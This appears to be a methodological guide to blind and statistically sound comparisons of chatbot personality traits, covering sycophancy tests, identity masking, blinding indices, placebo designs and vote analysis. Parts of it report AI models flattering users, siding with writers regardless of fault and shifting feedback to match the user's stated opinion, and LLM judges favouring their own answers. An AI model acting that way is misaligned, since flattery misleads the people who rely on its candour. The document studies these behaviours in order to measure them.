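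OpenAI's testers also knew they were trying a new version, which may have made them look for changes. A blind comparison with the old version would have shown whether they could still tell the difference. The company needed a test designed to measure sycophancy to find out whether that was the difference.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure candour more directly with prompts for which they already know what a candid reply would contain. The table describes four such tests. Each needs a control, because a model could pass through a crude habit such as criticising everything.

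| Test | What the researcher does | Candid reply | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Puts a mistake into a piece of work and asks for feedback | Points out the mistake | The same work without the mistake |
| Both sides | Describes one dispute from each person's point of view, in separate chats | Gives the same verdict on who was at fault | A count of the disputes in which the model blames the writer both times |
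| Pressure | Disputes a correct answer without giving a good reason | Keeps the answer | A wrong answer, disputed with good evidence |
| Unknowable fact | Asks for something the model has no way of knowing | Says that it doesn't know | Similar questions that the model can answer |

Anyone can try a simple version of the both-sides test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree both times, though the two answers can't both be right. The questions need separate chats, because otherwise the model could stay consistent with its first answer.

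Naveed and Fain ran the both-sides test on 1,591 pairs of posts, much as Wang and colleagues did with 100. But a model that blamed every writer would get a perfect score, because it would never take both sides. The researcher should therefore also count how often a model blames the writer in both versions.

Stubbornness can also look like candour in a pressure test. A model that never changes its answers will keep the wrong ones as well as the correct ones. Naveed and Fain's results show that changing an answer isn't always a failure. The objective persona changed its answer in the first two rounds on about 29 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, but only 18 per cent of its final answers were wrong, so at least some of the changed answers must have ended up correct.

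In these tests, a lack of knowledge can also look like a lack of candour. If a model doesn't point out a planted error in a tax calculation, it may be flattering the user or it may be bad at tax. To separate the two, the researcher can first ask about the calculation neutrally, without saying whose it is, and then ask as a user who says how proud they are of the work, sampling each version several times. If the model usually points out the error in the neutral version but usually doesn't in the other, ignorance can't explain the difference.

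Researchers can detect some kinds of flattery without knowing the right answer. In their feedback test, Naveed and Fain compared comments on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics with and without the words "I really like". Leaving out ties, an impartial model's comments should be more positive with those words about half the time. The baseline's comments were more positive with them 94.7 per cent of the time, so the user's opinion was clearly affecting its feedback.

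Disputes between people rarely have a known right answer, so researchers often use a consensus in its place. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. Reddit users can be mistaken, and they may be harsher than other people, so disagreeing with them isn't proof of flattery. There is more reason to suspect flattery when the same model also changes its verdict depending on who tells the story.

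### A blunt model that is less candid than a gentle one

A gentle reply, like the one that praised a business plan and then pointed out its arithmetic error, can be more candid than a blunt one. A researcher could measure this by having a gentle model and a blunt model check teachers' budgets for school trips. One budget might give the cost of 40 tickets at £18 each as £620 instead of £720. The gentle model might usually start with praise, while the blunt one might complain about the layout and the spending.

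Suppose the researcher runs all the tests that suit this kind of work, with 50 prompts in each row. These numbers are invented.

| Result | Gentle model | Blunt model |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted error | 41 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Reported an error in a correct budget | 4 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Kept a correct total when the user disputed it | 44 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Admitted that it couldn't know next year's ticket price | 40 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

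The gentle model did better on every test. It found 82 per cent of the planted errors and the blunt model found 56 per cent, a gap of 26 percentage points. With only 50 budgets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 43 points. The gentle model is therefore very probably better at finding such errors, but by an uncertain margin.

The blunt model's false alarms would matter even more in ordinary use, where most budgets are correct. If one budget in ten contains an error, and the rates in the table hold, only 17 per cent of the blunt model's error reports would be right, compared with 53 per cent of the gentle model's. A teacher who valued the blunt model for its criticism would spend a lot of time checking sums that were correct.

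With other models, the results could be reversed. A gentle model might bury the error under so much praise that the teacher misses it, and a blunt one might state it in the first line. The researcher should therefore decide in advance how clearly a reply must state the error to count.

If 100 raters read these replies without checking the sums, nearly all might call the blunt model more candid, and their verdict would be reliable but wrong. The researcher could then show them the correct total beside each reply and ask them to rate candour again. If the ratings changed sharply, as trust did in Warren and colleagues' experiment, the first ratings had probably measured tone.

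## How to hide a model's identity and check that it stayed hidden

Even with the names removed from two sets of replies, a rater who has used one of the models for a year may recognise it by its bullet points. What they have heard about the brand can then affect their judgement, just as it could if the name were shown.

Researchers cannot hide a model's identity from software. The classifier that accurately identified five chatbots used whole replies, but one-word answers can be enough. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". Forty answers identified the right model 92.5 per cent of the time. Human raters are far worse at identifying models, so researchers only have to remove the clues that people use.

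### What gives a model away

| Clue | Remedy | What the remedy destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Its name for itself | Replace the names of models and companies with a neutral word | Little, unless the test is about how models describe themselves |
| Speed | Start every reply after the same delay and show the text at the same rate | The briskness or apparent deliberation that users would notice |
| Length | Set the same word limit for both models | Brevity or thoroughness, and perhaps the sentence that admits a doubt |
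| Emoji | Delete them | Some of the playfulness and warmth |
| Layout | Convert everything to plain text | Clarity, and the emphasis on a warning in bold |
| Stock phrases | Cut habitual openings, or have another model paraphrase the reply | A little of the model's voice, or most of it |
| Refusals | Leave out prompts that either model refuses, and report refusal rates separately | Differences in how preachy or evasive the refusals are |

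Response speed affects users' impressions even when it doesn't reveal the model. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people work with GPT-4o, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 and 6.11 in the slower groups. But in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), slower virtual characters seemed less competent and made a worse impression.

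The simplest way to hide differences in response speed is to collect the replies beforehand and show them complete. For live conversations, Tan and colleagues held back each reply until a set delay had passed, then displayed it at a fixed rate. The delay has to be at least as long as the slower model needs, and even then replies can appear late. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 per cent longer than the set delay.

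Layout is a strong clue to a model's identity. When Sun and colleagues replaced the text of each reply with "xxx" and kept only the formatting, such as headings and lists, their classifier still identified the right chatbot 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Wording is harder to disguise. The classifier was right 91 per cent of the time after another model paraphrased the replies, and 58 per cent after it summarised them. Summaries hide the model better, but they leave hardly any of its manner to rate.

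Editing finished replies, for example by deleting emoji, is safer than asking the models to write differently, because an instruction can change more than the feature it targets. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to adopt particular styles and measured the effects. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made six of the models seem less professional to an automated judge. When the researchers tried to restore the lost quality, they often weakened the style they had asked for. Telling two models to be "neutral and brief" may therefore create differences between them that wouldn't otherwise exist.

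### Running a natural and a standardised version

These remedies can remove much of the personality being tested, so a researcher should run two versions of the study. In the natural version, raters see the replies as the models wrote them, without the models' names. In the standardised version, other raters see the same replies in plain text, without emoji or stock openings.

Suppose raters find model A warmer than model B in 64 per cent of natural pairs and 55 per cent of standardised ones. A's wording still gives it some advantage, but 9 points depended on what the researcher removed, such as emoji. Raters may have found the emoji warm, or they may have recognised A from them and been influenced by its reputation for warmth. Asking raters to guess the author in both versions can help to separate these explanations. If they guess equally well in both, recognition probably doesn't account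 for the 9 points.

Another approach is to leave the replies alone and adjust the results statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much length and formatting affected votes, along with the strength of each model. They measured the difference in length as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

By this measure, replies of 500 and 520 tokens (short pieces of text) differ by 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Of the features tested, length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

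This adjustment doesn't hide anything from voters, so they can still recognise a model. It may also remove too much, because some replies are longer for a good reason. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone. That may be useful for comparing competence, but in a study of warmth it would remove much of what the researcher wanted to measure.

### Who has to be blind

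Raters shouldn't collect the replies they will later judge. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant put 62 questions to ten models, saved the 620 replies and later rated them with the names hidden. Participants had spent hours with the named models and could have learned how each one tended to reply, even though they were unlikely to have remembered every reply.

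Raters can also learn a model's habits during a test. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. But the site reveals the names after each vote, so regular visitors can get better at recognising models with each vote. A study can avoid this by keeping the names secret until all the ratings are in.

In a double-blind test, neither the raters nor the staff who deal with them know which model is which. Staff who know may reveal a model's identity when answering a rater's question, or be quicker to exclude a careless rating when it hurts their favourite model. Whoever analyses the results should also see only code names until they have decided which ratings to exclude.

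The person who picks the prompts can bias a test without meeting a rater. Someone who knows that model A handles grief well might include ten prompts about bereavement and think they are natural choices. It is better to draw prompts at random from a collection of real requests and fix the list before anyone sees a reply.

### Recording exactly what was tested

A code name is useful only if the researcher knows which model it stands for. Parikh used one-word answers to check 96 connections to 13 freely downloadable models, all through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. The answers from 92 connections matched the advertised model. One connection sold as Llama 4 Maverick served Gemma 4, a different company's model.

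Models accessed through the API can also receive hidden text along with the user's question. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 used 1,247 input tokens, while the same question to GPT-4o used 12. Differences in how models divide text into tokens can't explain a hundredfold gap, so someone had added about 1,200 tokens to the Grok question. Parikh could not see this text or tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it.

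Researchers should therefore record the hosting company, the exact version, the date, the system prompt and the settings for randomness, reasoning and memory. They should also collect both models' replies over the same days, so that a change in one service is less likely to be mistaken for a difference in character. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a developer to choose the system prompt for its own model, so the ranking can partly reflect that choice.

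The consumer product adds more settings, and Storyboard18 reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT users could choose more or less enthusiasm, emoji, headers and lists. To test a claim about the ChatGPT app, a researcher could collect replies from new accounts with the default settings and copy them onto a neutral page. For a claim about the underlying model, the API is usually the better source, though Wang and colleagues' comparison of the API and the app shows that API results may not hold in the app.

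### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can check the blind directly by asking raters which model they think wrote a reply and letting them answer "don't know". *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* warns that there is no established way to ask this question or analyse the answers, so researchers should decide on the wording and the analysis before the study starts. The question should come after all the ratings, because raters who expect to identify the model behind the next reply may start looking for clues instead of reading it normally.

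One common measure is Bang's blinding index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare with two others:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, −1 that everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 that there were as many right guesses as wrong ones. Suppose 400 raters each read one reply, and each of the two models wrote 200 of the replies.

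| Author of the reply | Correct | Incorrect | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 60 | (90 − 50) / 200 = 0.20 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 70 | (70 − 60) / 200 = 0.05 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.09 to 0.31 for A and −0.06 to 0.16 for B. Some raters apparently recognised A, while the guesses about B are compatible with chance. Leaving out the 60 people who answered "don't know" would raise A's index to 0.29 and make the blind look worse than it was. Researchers sometimes treat an index within 0.2 or 0.3 of zero as acceptable, but these limits are only rules of thumb.

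The index must be calculated separately for each model, and the results make sense only together. *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device* reports a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo that gave some households a real filter and others a placebo. Most households assumed they had the real filter, whichever they had received. Of the 99 households with a real filter, 97 guessed correctly, for an index of 0.96, which on its own would suggest that the blind had failed completely. But 74 of the 93 placebo households also thought their filter was real, for an index of about −0.6. Raters might similarly guess "ChatGPT" for almost any reply because it is the chatbot they know best.

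Blinding can work even on experts with strong expectations. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated the index for a French experiment in which renowned soloists tried new and old violins. It was −0.09 for the new violins and 0.14 for the old ones, both compatible with guessing.

### Correct guesses that do no harm

Raters may guess a model's identity correctly because of the trait the researcher is testing. Suppose model A is warmer and people know it for its warmth. A rater reads an anonymous reply, finds it warm, and guesses A. The index rises even though only the warmth revealed the model and the guess did not influence the rating. Clinical trials have the same problem when patients feel better and so guess that they got the drug.

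People who can identify an answer's source don't necessarily rate it with bias. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people guessed well above chance whether a therapist or a language model had written an answer. Their ability to tell did not significantly predict their ratings, though this doesn't rule out a small influence.

If raters can identify model A by its warmth, keeping only the ratings from people who answered "don't know" will make the real difference between the models look too small, because those people will mostly have read model A's less typical replies. Asking raters why they made their guess is more useful, since "it sounded kind" is a less worrying reason than "it always uses that green tick".

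### Two models, two names, four cells

A researcher can also measure the name's influence directly by changing it. Marlatt and colleagues developed a suitable design for alcohol research in 1973. They told half their participants that their drinks contained alcohol and the other half that they didn't, but only some of the drinks in each half contained it. According to *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995), how much people drank depended on whether they believed their drinks contained alcohol, not on whether they did. Later studies found that impairment on movement and memory tasks depended mostly on the alcohol itself.

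This is called the balanced placebo design, and it works equally well with two models and two names. Festor and colleagues used the same layout with human and AI authors. These invented ratings show how warm readers find each reply, out of 100:

| | Shown with A's name | Shown with B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 70 | 58 |
| Written by B | 60 | 52 |

The behaviour effect is the difference between the averages of the two rows, and the name effect is the difference between the averages of the two columns:

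Behaviour effect = (70 + 58)/2 − (60 + 52)/2 = 8 points

Name effect = (70 + 60)/2 − (58 + 52)/2 = 10 points

In an ordinary comparison, where users see the true names, A would score 70 and B 52, an 18-point gap that is the sum of the two effects. Users who call A warmer are right, but more than half of the difference they report comes from the name.

The interaction shows whether the name works equally well on both models' replies:

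Interaction = (70 − 58) − (60 − 52) = 4 points

A's name adds 12 points to the ratings of A's own replies and 8 to those of B's. The name may add more to A's replies because readers notice warmth more readily when they expect it and the text is warm. But this 4-point difference is an interaction, and interactions are hard to measure. If 400 raters each read one reply, 100 in each cell, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error is about 4 points for the behaviour and name effects and 8 for the interaction, so an interaction of 4 could easily be due to chance.

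Adding a group that sees no names shows whether A's name raises ratings or B's lowers them. The researcher should also ask afterwards whether readers noticed the name and believed it. Readers won't easily believe that B wrote a reply full of A's habits, so this design needs disguised replies as much as a blind test does.

### Telling participants that some names are false

Two of the four cells involve lying to participants. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, distinguish this from an ordinary blind trial, in which researchers withhold information but say nothing false. They recommend "authorised deception", which means telling people before they agree to take part that the study will mislead some participants, and explaining the deception at the end.

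Such a warning could make readers suspicious of every name. The little evidence that Miller and colleagues found is reassuring. In one experiment, 68 psychology students judged responsibility in a rape case after hearing a true or false account of the verdict. Warning half of them about possible misinformation made no difference. But psychology students may expect deception anyway, and a study that small could have missed a modest effect.

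The American Psychological Association's guidelines allow deception only if it has enough value and no effective honest alternative is feasible. Researchers studying chatbots often have an honest alternative, which is to show one group the models' true names and another group no names. If model A leads by 18 points with names and 8 without, the names probably account for the other 10. This method gives less detail than the four cells and works only if the second group doesn't recognise the models.

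A researcher who uses false names should tell each participant at the debriefing which replies had them. Otherwise, someone who read a callous reply under the wrong name may go on blaming a company whose model didn't write it.

### What names do to automated judges

Researchers can easily test language models as judges with false names, because models need no debriefing. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write blog posts on ten subjects and judge all 30 posts. The judges saw no names, the true names or one of two sets of false names. False names shifted a model's share of votes for best post by up to 50 percentage points, and scores for separate qualities by up to 12.

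Judges were generally more likely to choose a post labelled with Claude's name and less likely to choose one labelled with Gemini's. When Claude was the judge, it chose its own posts 60 per cent of the time when they were correctly labelled and 18 per cent when they were labelled as Gemini's. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten subjects, and newer models may behave differently.

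*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding the models' names had a much smaller effect on self-preference. Eight models answered 620 medical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each. With the names hidden, models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked them. On 200 questions that the models ranked both with and without the names, showing the names reduced this bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions.

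These results are compatible. Suppose the name "Claude" made all eight judges rank Claude's answers one place higher. The rank Claude gave itself and the average rank the other judges gave it would improve equally, so the measure of self-preference would stay the same. The medical study therefore shows that names hardly affected how much judges favoured their own answers, but it can't exclude a brand effect that all the judges shared.

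Even the effect on self-preference varies. *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed little bias towards its own answers in a blind test but favoured them when they were identified.

Hiding names from automated judges is still worthwhile, but most of the self-preference in the medical study appeared even when names were hidden. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Models also favoured answers from their own family about as much as they favoured their own, though the family average includes each model's own answers. A comparison of Claude with Gemini should therefore use judges from other companies, and people should check a sample of the verdicts.

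### Long relationships and memory

A few anonymous replies may not show what devoted users value in a chatbot that they have talked to for months and that has stored details about their family and work. These users might object that blind testing doesn't apply to them, but this is mainly a problem with short tests, and a blind test can last for weeks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted one model's internal calculations to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some versions could draw on the person's earlier conversations. Because all five came from the same model, differences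 between brands can't explain the results.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. Access to earlier conversations did not significantly change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model.

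Short tests can therefore exaggerate the lasting appeal of warmth, and they can also miss attachment. People were about 6 points sadder on average when their conversations with the warm versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. So the devoted users are right that time matters, but this trial gives little support to the idea that memory does. The trial covered only a month of assigned conversations, so it is weak evidence about people who chose their chatbot and have used it for years.

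To compare two commercial chatbots in the same way, a researcher could put both behind one plain website with its own memory. Long-time users who are sure they would notice a change could volunteer for a hidden switch. The website would change the model in one of eight weeks, chosen at random for each person, and carry the same memory over to the new model. At the end, each volunteer would say which week the switch happened. About one in eight would be right by guessing. If there were 20 volunteers, guessing would produce 8 or more correct answers in only about two of every thousand such studies.

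## How to design and analyse repeated comparisons

A hidden switch can show whether a long-time user notices a new model, but finding out whether model A is warmer than model B for people in general takes many raters, many prompts and a way to analyse the votes together. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether A is warmer when people ask for personal advice, using 100 prompts and 120 raters. Before anyone rates a reply, the researcher writes down the traits, the source of the prompts, the number of raters and the analysis, so that the results can't influence those choices.

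### Choosing the traits and the prompts

Two or three traits are enough for a comparison. If two models behaved identically and a researcher tested each of 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5 per cent level, there would be a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. With three traits, the chance is 14 per cent. A simple solution is to name warmth as the main trait and treat the others, perhaps formality and humour, as secondary. Splitting the 5 per cent equally among three traits also works, but it requires about a third more votes.

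Raters then say which reply in each pair is warmer, or that the two are about the same. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can be easier to say which of two replies is friendlier than to score each one consistently. Asking which reply is better would not be a substitute, because people vote for many things besides warmth. When Findeis and colleagues had an AI judge compare the replies in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the traits most closely associated with winning were structured formatting and length, though the associations were weak (0.17 and 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1).

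If the researcher also wants to know which model people prefer, the order of the questions matters. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, raters listened to two anonymous samples and chose a winner. The software locked that choice before showing them questions about six specific qualities. This stops those questions from influencing the overall verdict, but the verdict can still influence the later answers. A study of warmth should therefore ask about warmth first, or ask different raters about overall preference.

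Candour needs separate tests with known answers.

The prompts should come from a population that the researcher can describe, such as all the English requests for personal advice in a month of conversations that users agreed to share. A computer picks 100 at random, and both models get the same text. Using the same prompts rules out differences between users' prompts as an explanation for the results, and picking them at random prevents the researcher from choosing prompts that favour one model. If one model is warmer on these prompts, that is only weak evidence that it is also warmer when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

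### Building the pairs

Models A and B each answer every prompt three times, in new conversations and over the same few days. Each time a rater sees a prompt, the software randomly picks one of A's three replies and one of B's, so a single unusually kind reply can't decide the result for that prompt. The software also removes the models' names and shows A's reply first in half of the comparisons.

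Each rater judges 26 pairs of replies in a random order. Twenty are real pairs, with one reply from model A and one from model B. Four are placebo pairs, in which both replies come from the same model. Two of these use A and two use B, because one model's replies may vary more than the other's. The other two repeat pairs the rater has already judged, one with the replies on the same sides and one with them swapped. Raters don't know that the session includes placebo pairs or repeats, and they try to guess the models' identities only after finishing all the ratings.

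The software draws a separate random set of prompts for each rater, so the sets overlap and about 24 people judge each prompt. Dividing the raters into groups and giving everyone in a group the same prompts would be easier, but if one group strongly favoured A, the researcher would have trouble telling whether the people or the prompts were unusual.

Ratings collected in such batches contain less information than the same number of independent ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled ratings of online comments that groups of people had judged in batches of 20. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other. On several measures, detecting the difference took at least 500 ratings when they ignored the batches and at least 2,500 when they took them into account.

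### A model of each choice

The researcher could simply count the votes for A, but a statistical model can separate the influences on each vote. A common choice is an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives every competitor a score:

log-odds of preferring A = (A's score − B's score) + order term + prompt effect + rater effect

Here "preferring A" means choosing A's reply as the warmer one. The log-odds of preferring A are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. A value of 0 means an even choice, 0.2 means about 55 to 45 in A's favour, and 0.4 means about 60 to 40.

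| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A's score − B's score | A's advantage for a typical prompt and rater, with the effect of order removed | +0.2 |
| Order term | The advantage of being read first, added if A comes first and subtracted if B does | +0.3 |
| Prompt effect | How much more this prompt favours A than a typical prompt does | +0.4 |
| Rater effect | How much more this rater favours A than a typical rater does | −0.3 |

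In this example the log-odds are 0.6, so the rater has a 65 per cent chance of choosing A. If the same rater read B first, the order term would become −0.3 and the log-odds would be 0, so the rater would be equally likely to choose A or B.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, since adding ten to both would change nothing. With many models, researchers usually fix the average score at a convenient number. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French chatbot arena, uses 1,000. Similarly, the prompt effect excludes anything that makes both replies warmer, and the rater effect excludes a rater's general generosity, because both cancel out in a comparison. A fuller statistical model would also include an effect for each reply, since people who see the same unusually kind reply are not giving independent evidence about the AI model that wrote it.

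The analysis still needs an order term when the order is balanced. Suppose A's advantage in warmth is 0.5 and the order term is 2, both in log-odds, so raters usually choose the reply they read first. A wins 92 per cent of the time when it comes first and 18 per cent when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.21, less than half the true advantage. The average favours the right model but understates its advantage, because order decides most choices and warmth changes few of them.

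Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how large this shrinkage is. If D is the share of raters who choose the first of two equally good replies minus the share who choose the second, leaving out the order term multiplies a small advantage by about

1 − D²

They confirmed the formula on AI judges, some of which are extremely biased. One judge, shown the same replies in both orders, chose the first reply in more than 99 per cent of judgements. About 61 per cent of people tasting chewing gum preferred the first piece, which would give a factor of roughly 0.95, close enough to 1 that it hardly matters. Programmers accepted the top suggestion 86 per cent of the time, which would give a factor of about 0.48.

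### What to do with ties

Suppose 100 votes on real pairs give 44 to A, 36 to B and 20 ties. Leaving out the ties gives A 44 of 80 decisive votes, or 55 per cent. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model, as Liu and colleagues do, gives A 54 per cent. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses half-votes for one ranking and a third method, Davidson's model, for another.

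Davidson's model, the one used in Prolific's HUMAINE study, treats a tie as a separate outcome, with wins for A, ties and wins for B in the proportions

e^η : ν : e^−η

The researcher combines it with the choice model by setting η to half the log-odds. In this example, η is 0.1 and ν is 0.5. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that Davidson and Beaver added order effects to this kind of model in 1977. The model can therefore do everything this study needs.

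Whichever method researchers use, they should report the share of ties. A lead of 55 to 45 among decisive votes is much less noticeable to users if four-fifths of all votes are ties than if one-fifth are.

### Prompts are a sample too

Most researchers accept that they need more than a few raters, because the next few might disagree. They also need more than a few prompts, because the next few might give different results. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 about experiments on language, which often tested a handful of words and drew conclusions about words in general. Nearly 40 years later, Judd, Westfall and Kenny still called the problem "pervasive but largely ignored" in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012).

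Ignoring variation between prompts can produce convincing but false results. Suppose A and B are equally warm on average, but A does better on some prompts and B on others. The share of people choosing A varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A researcher who collects 2,000 votes on ten prompts and treats the votes as independent will calculate a margin of error of about 2 points either way. But the ten prompts will often favour one model by more than that, so the researcher will find a "significant" difference about half the time instead of 5 per cent of the time.

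Adding raters makes this mistake more likely. With 20,000 votes on the same ten prompts, the researcher would be wrong 83 per cent of the time, because the calculated margin of error would shrink while the error from the choice of prompts stayed the same. Such errors are plausible. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated Clark's problem and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate.

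Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommend a mixed model, which treats both the raters and the prompts as random samples. The software estimates the prompts' effects together, assuming that they follow a bell curve around zero. It estimates how widely they vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty about A's advantage. It does the same for raters.

The right margin of error also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all questions of that kind. The second estimate needs a wider margin, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all such questions. "A was warmer on these 100 prompts" is therefore easier to establish than "A is warmer when people ask for advice", which is the kind of claim users nearly always mean.

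### How many votes are enough

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of independent, decisive votes a comparison needs. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, it is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96 / δ²

where δ is the distance from an even split, so 0.05 for 55 to 45.

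| True split | Independent decisive votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | About 4,900 |
| 55 to 45 | About 780 |
| 60 to 40 | About 195 |
| 70 to 30 | About 50 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. Close contests are fairly common. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, each pair with at least 200 decisive votes, and found that the votes for six pairs were split 60 to 40 or closer.

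Lee suggests estimating the split from a pilot study of 30 to 100 votes, but a pilot that small is a poor guide. In Lee's example, 56 per cent of 50 votes favour one model. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 70 per cent, so the true split could be wide enough to detect with 50 votes, or there could be no difference. A better approach is to choose the smallest difference worth knowing about and plan for that. For the warmth study, the researcher chooses a split of 55 to 45.

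The figure of 780 assumes that every vote comes from a different person and concerns a different prompt. Two votes from someone who likes A's manner will tend to agree, and so will two votes on a prompt that suits A. When each rater judges a prompt at most once, the required number rises by a factor of about

1 + (votes per rater − 1) × ρ(rater) + (votes per prompt − 1) × ρ(prompt)

where ρ is the correlation between two votes with the same rater or the same prompt. If A's share of the votes varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between prompts, and by the same amount between raters, both correlations are 0.04. That looks negligible, but it adds up. The table assumes that each rater gives 16 decisive votes.

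| Prompts | Decisive votes needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 1,440 | 91 |
| 100 | About 1,770 | 111 |
| 50 | About 3,240 | 203 |
| 40 | About 5,530 | 346 |
| 31 or fewer | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A study with 31 prompts cannot have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 55 to 45 split, however many people vote, because the random choice of prompts alone creates too much uncertainty. With 100 prompts, the planned 120 raters are enough. The table assumes 16 decisive votes from each rater, which is what each rater's 20 real pairs will yield if a fifth of them end in ties.

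These numbers depend heavily on the correlations, which the researcher can only guess before collecting data. If raters had strong, fixed tastes, so that the correlation between one person's votes were 0.3, the study would need 387 raters. It would then make sense to recruit more people and ask each for fewer votes. By contrast, Lee found that correlation between votes on the same prompt added almost no uncertainty in Chatbot Arena, because visitors write their own prompts and rarely repeat one.

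Pandita and colleagues show that an analysis can overstate the evidence for a difference if it ignores the fact that each rater judges many items. They used 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, one comparison of two simulated models gave a p-value of 0.045 when the analysis accounted for who gave each rating, and 0.019 when it didn't. They recommend getting more raters for each item, but they were testing how well a model matched human ratings, and some of their measures depended on the full spread of opinion about each item, which takes many raters to estimate. When the goal is to estimate an average preference, adding prompts usually helps more once each prompt has a fair number of raters.

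The models may still differ even if the study finds no significant difference. To show that they are nearly equal, the researcher needs evidence that the true split is probably closer to even than 55 to 45 in either direction. A standard way to do this is to check that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between 45 and 55 per cent. If the true split were exactly even, about 860 independent votes would give an 80 per cent chance of passing this test.

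### What the placebo pairs and repeats add

Suppose raters call one reply warmer in 80 per cent of the real pairs and 65 per cent of the placebo pairs, in which both replies come from the same model. A difference between the models can't have caused the placebo reports, whether they are accurate or just guesses, so the 80 per cent figure alone is not strong evidence that people notice such a difference.

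The baseline for noticing a difference is therefore 65 per cent, and the real pairs exceed it by only 15 points. With 2,400 votes on real pairs and 480 on placebo pairs, the margin of error on that gap is about 5 points, or somewhat more after allowing for repeated votes from the same people. So the models' differences probably make people more likely to choose, but people would have made most of those choices even without any difference between the models.

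The direction of the votes has a different baseline, an even split. Raters might call one reply warmer in 65 per cent of both real and placebo pairs, yet favour A by 60 to 40 in the real ones. The split would show that A was warmer, although the overall rate would not. The researcher should therefore report both how often raters called one reply warmer and how those choices split between the models.

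Placebo pairs also test the order term. Since both replies come from the same model, any steady preference for the first must come from the order. If the order term is 0.3, raters should choose the first reply in about 57 per cent of the placebo pairs that have a winner.

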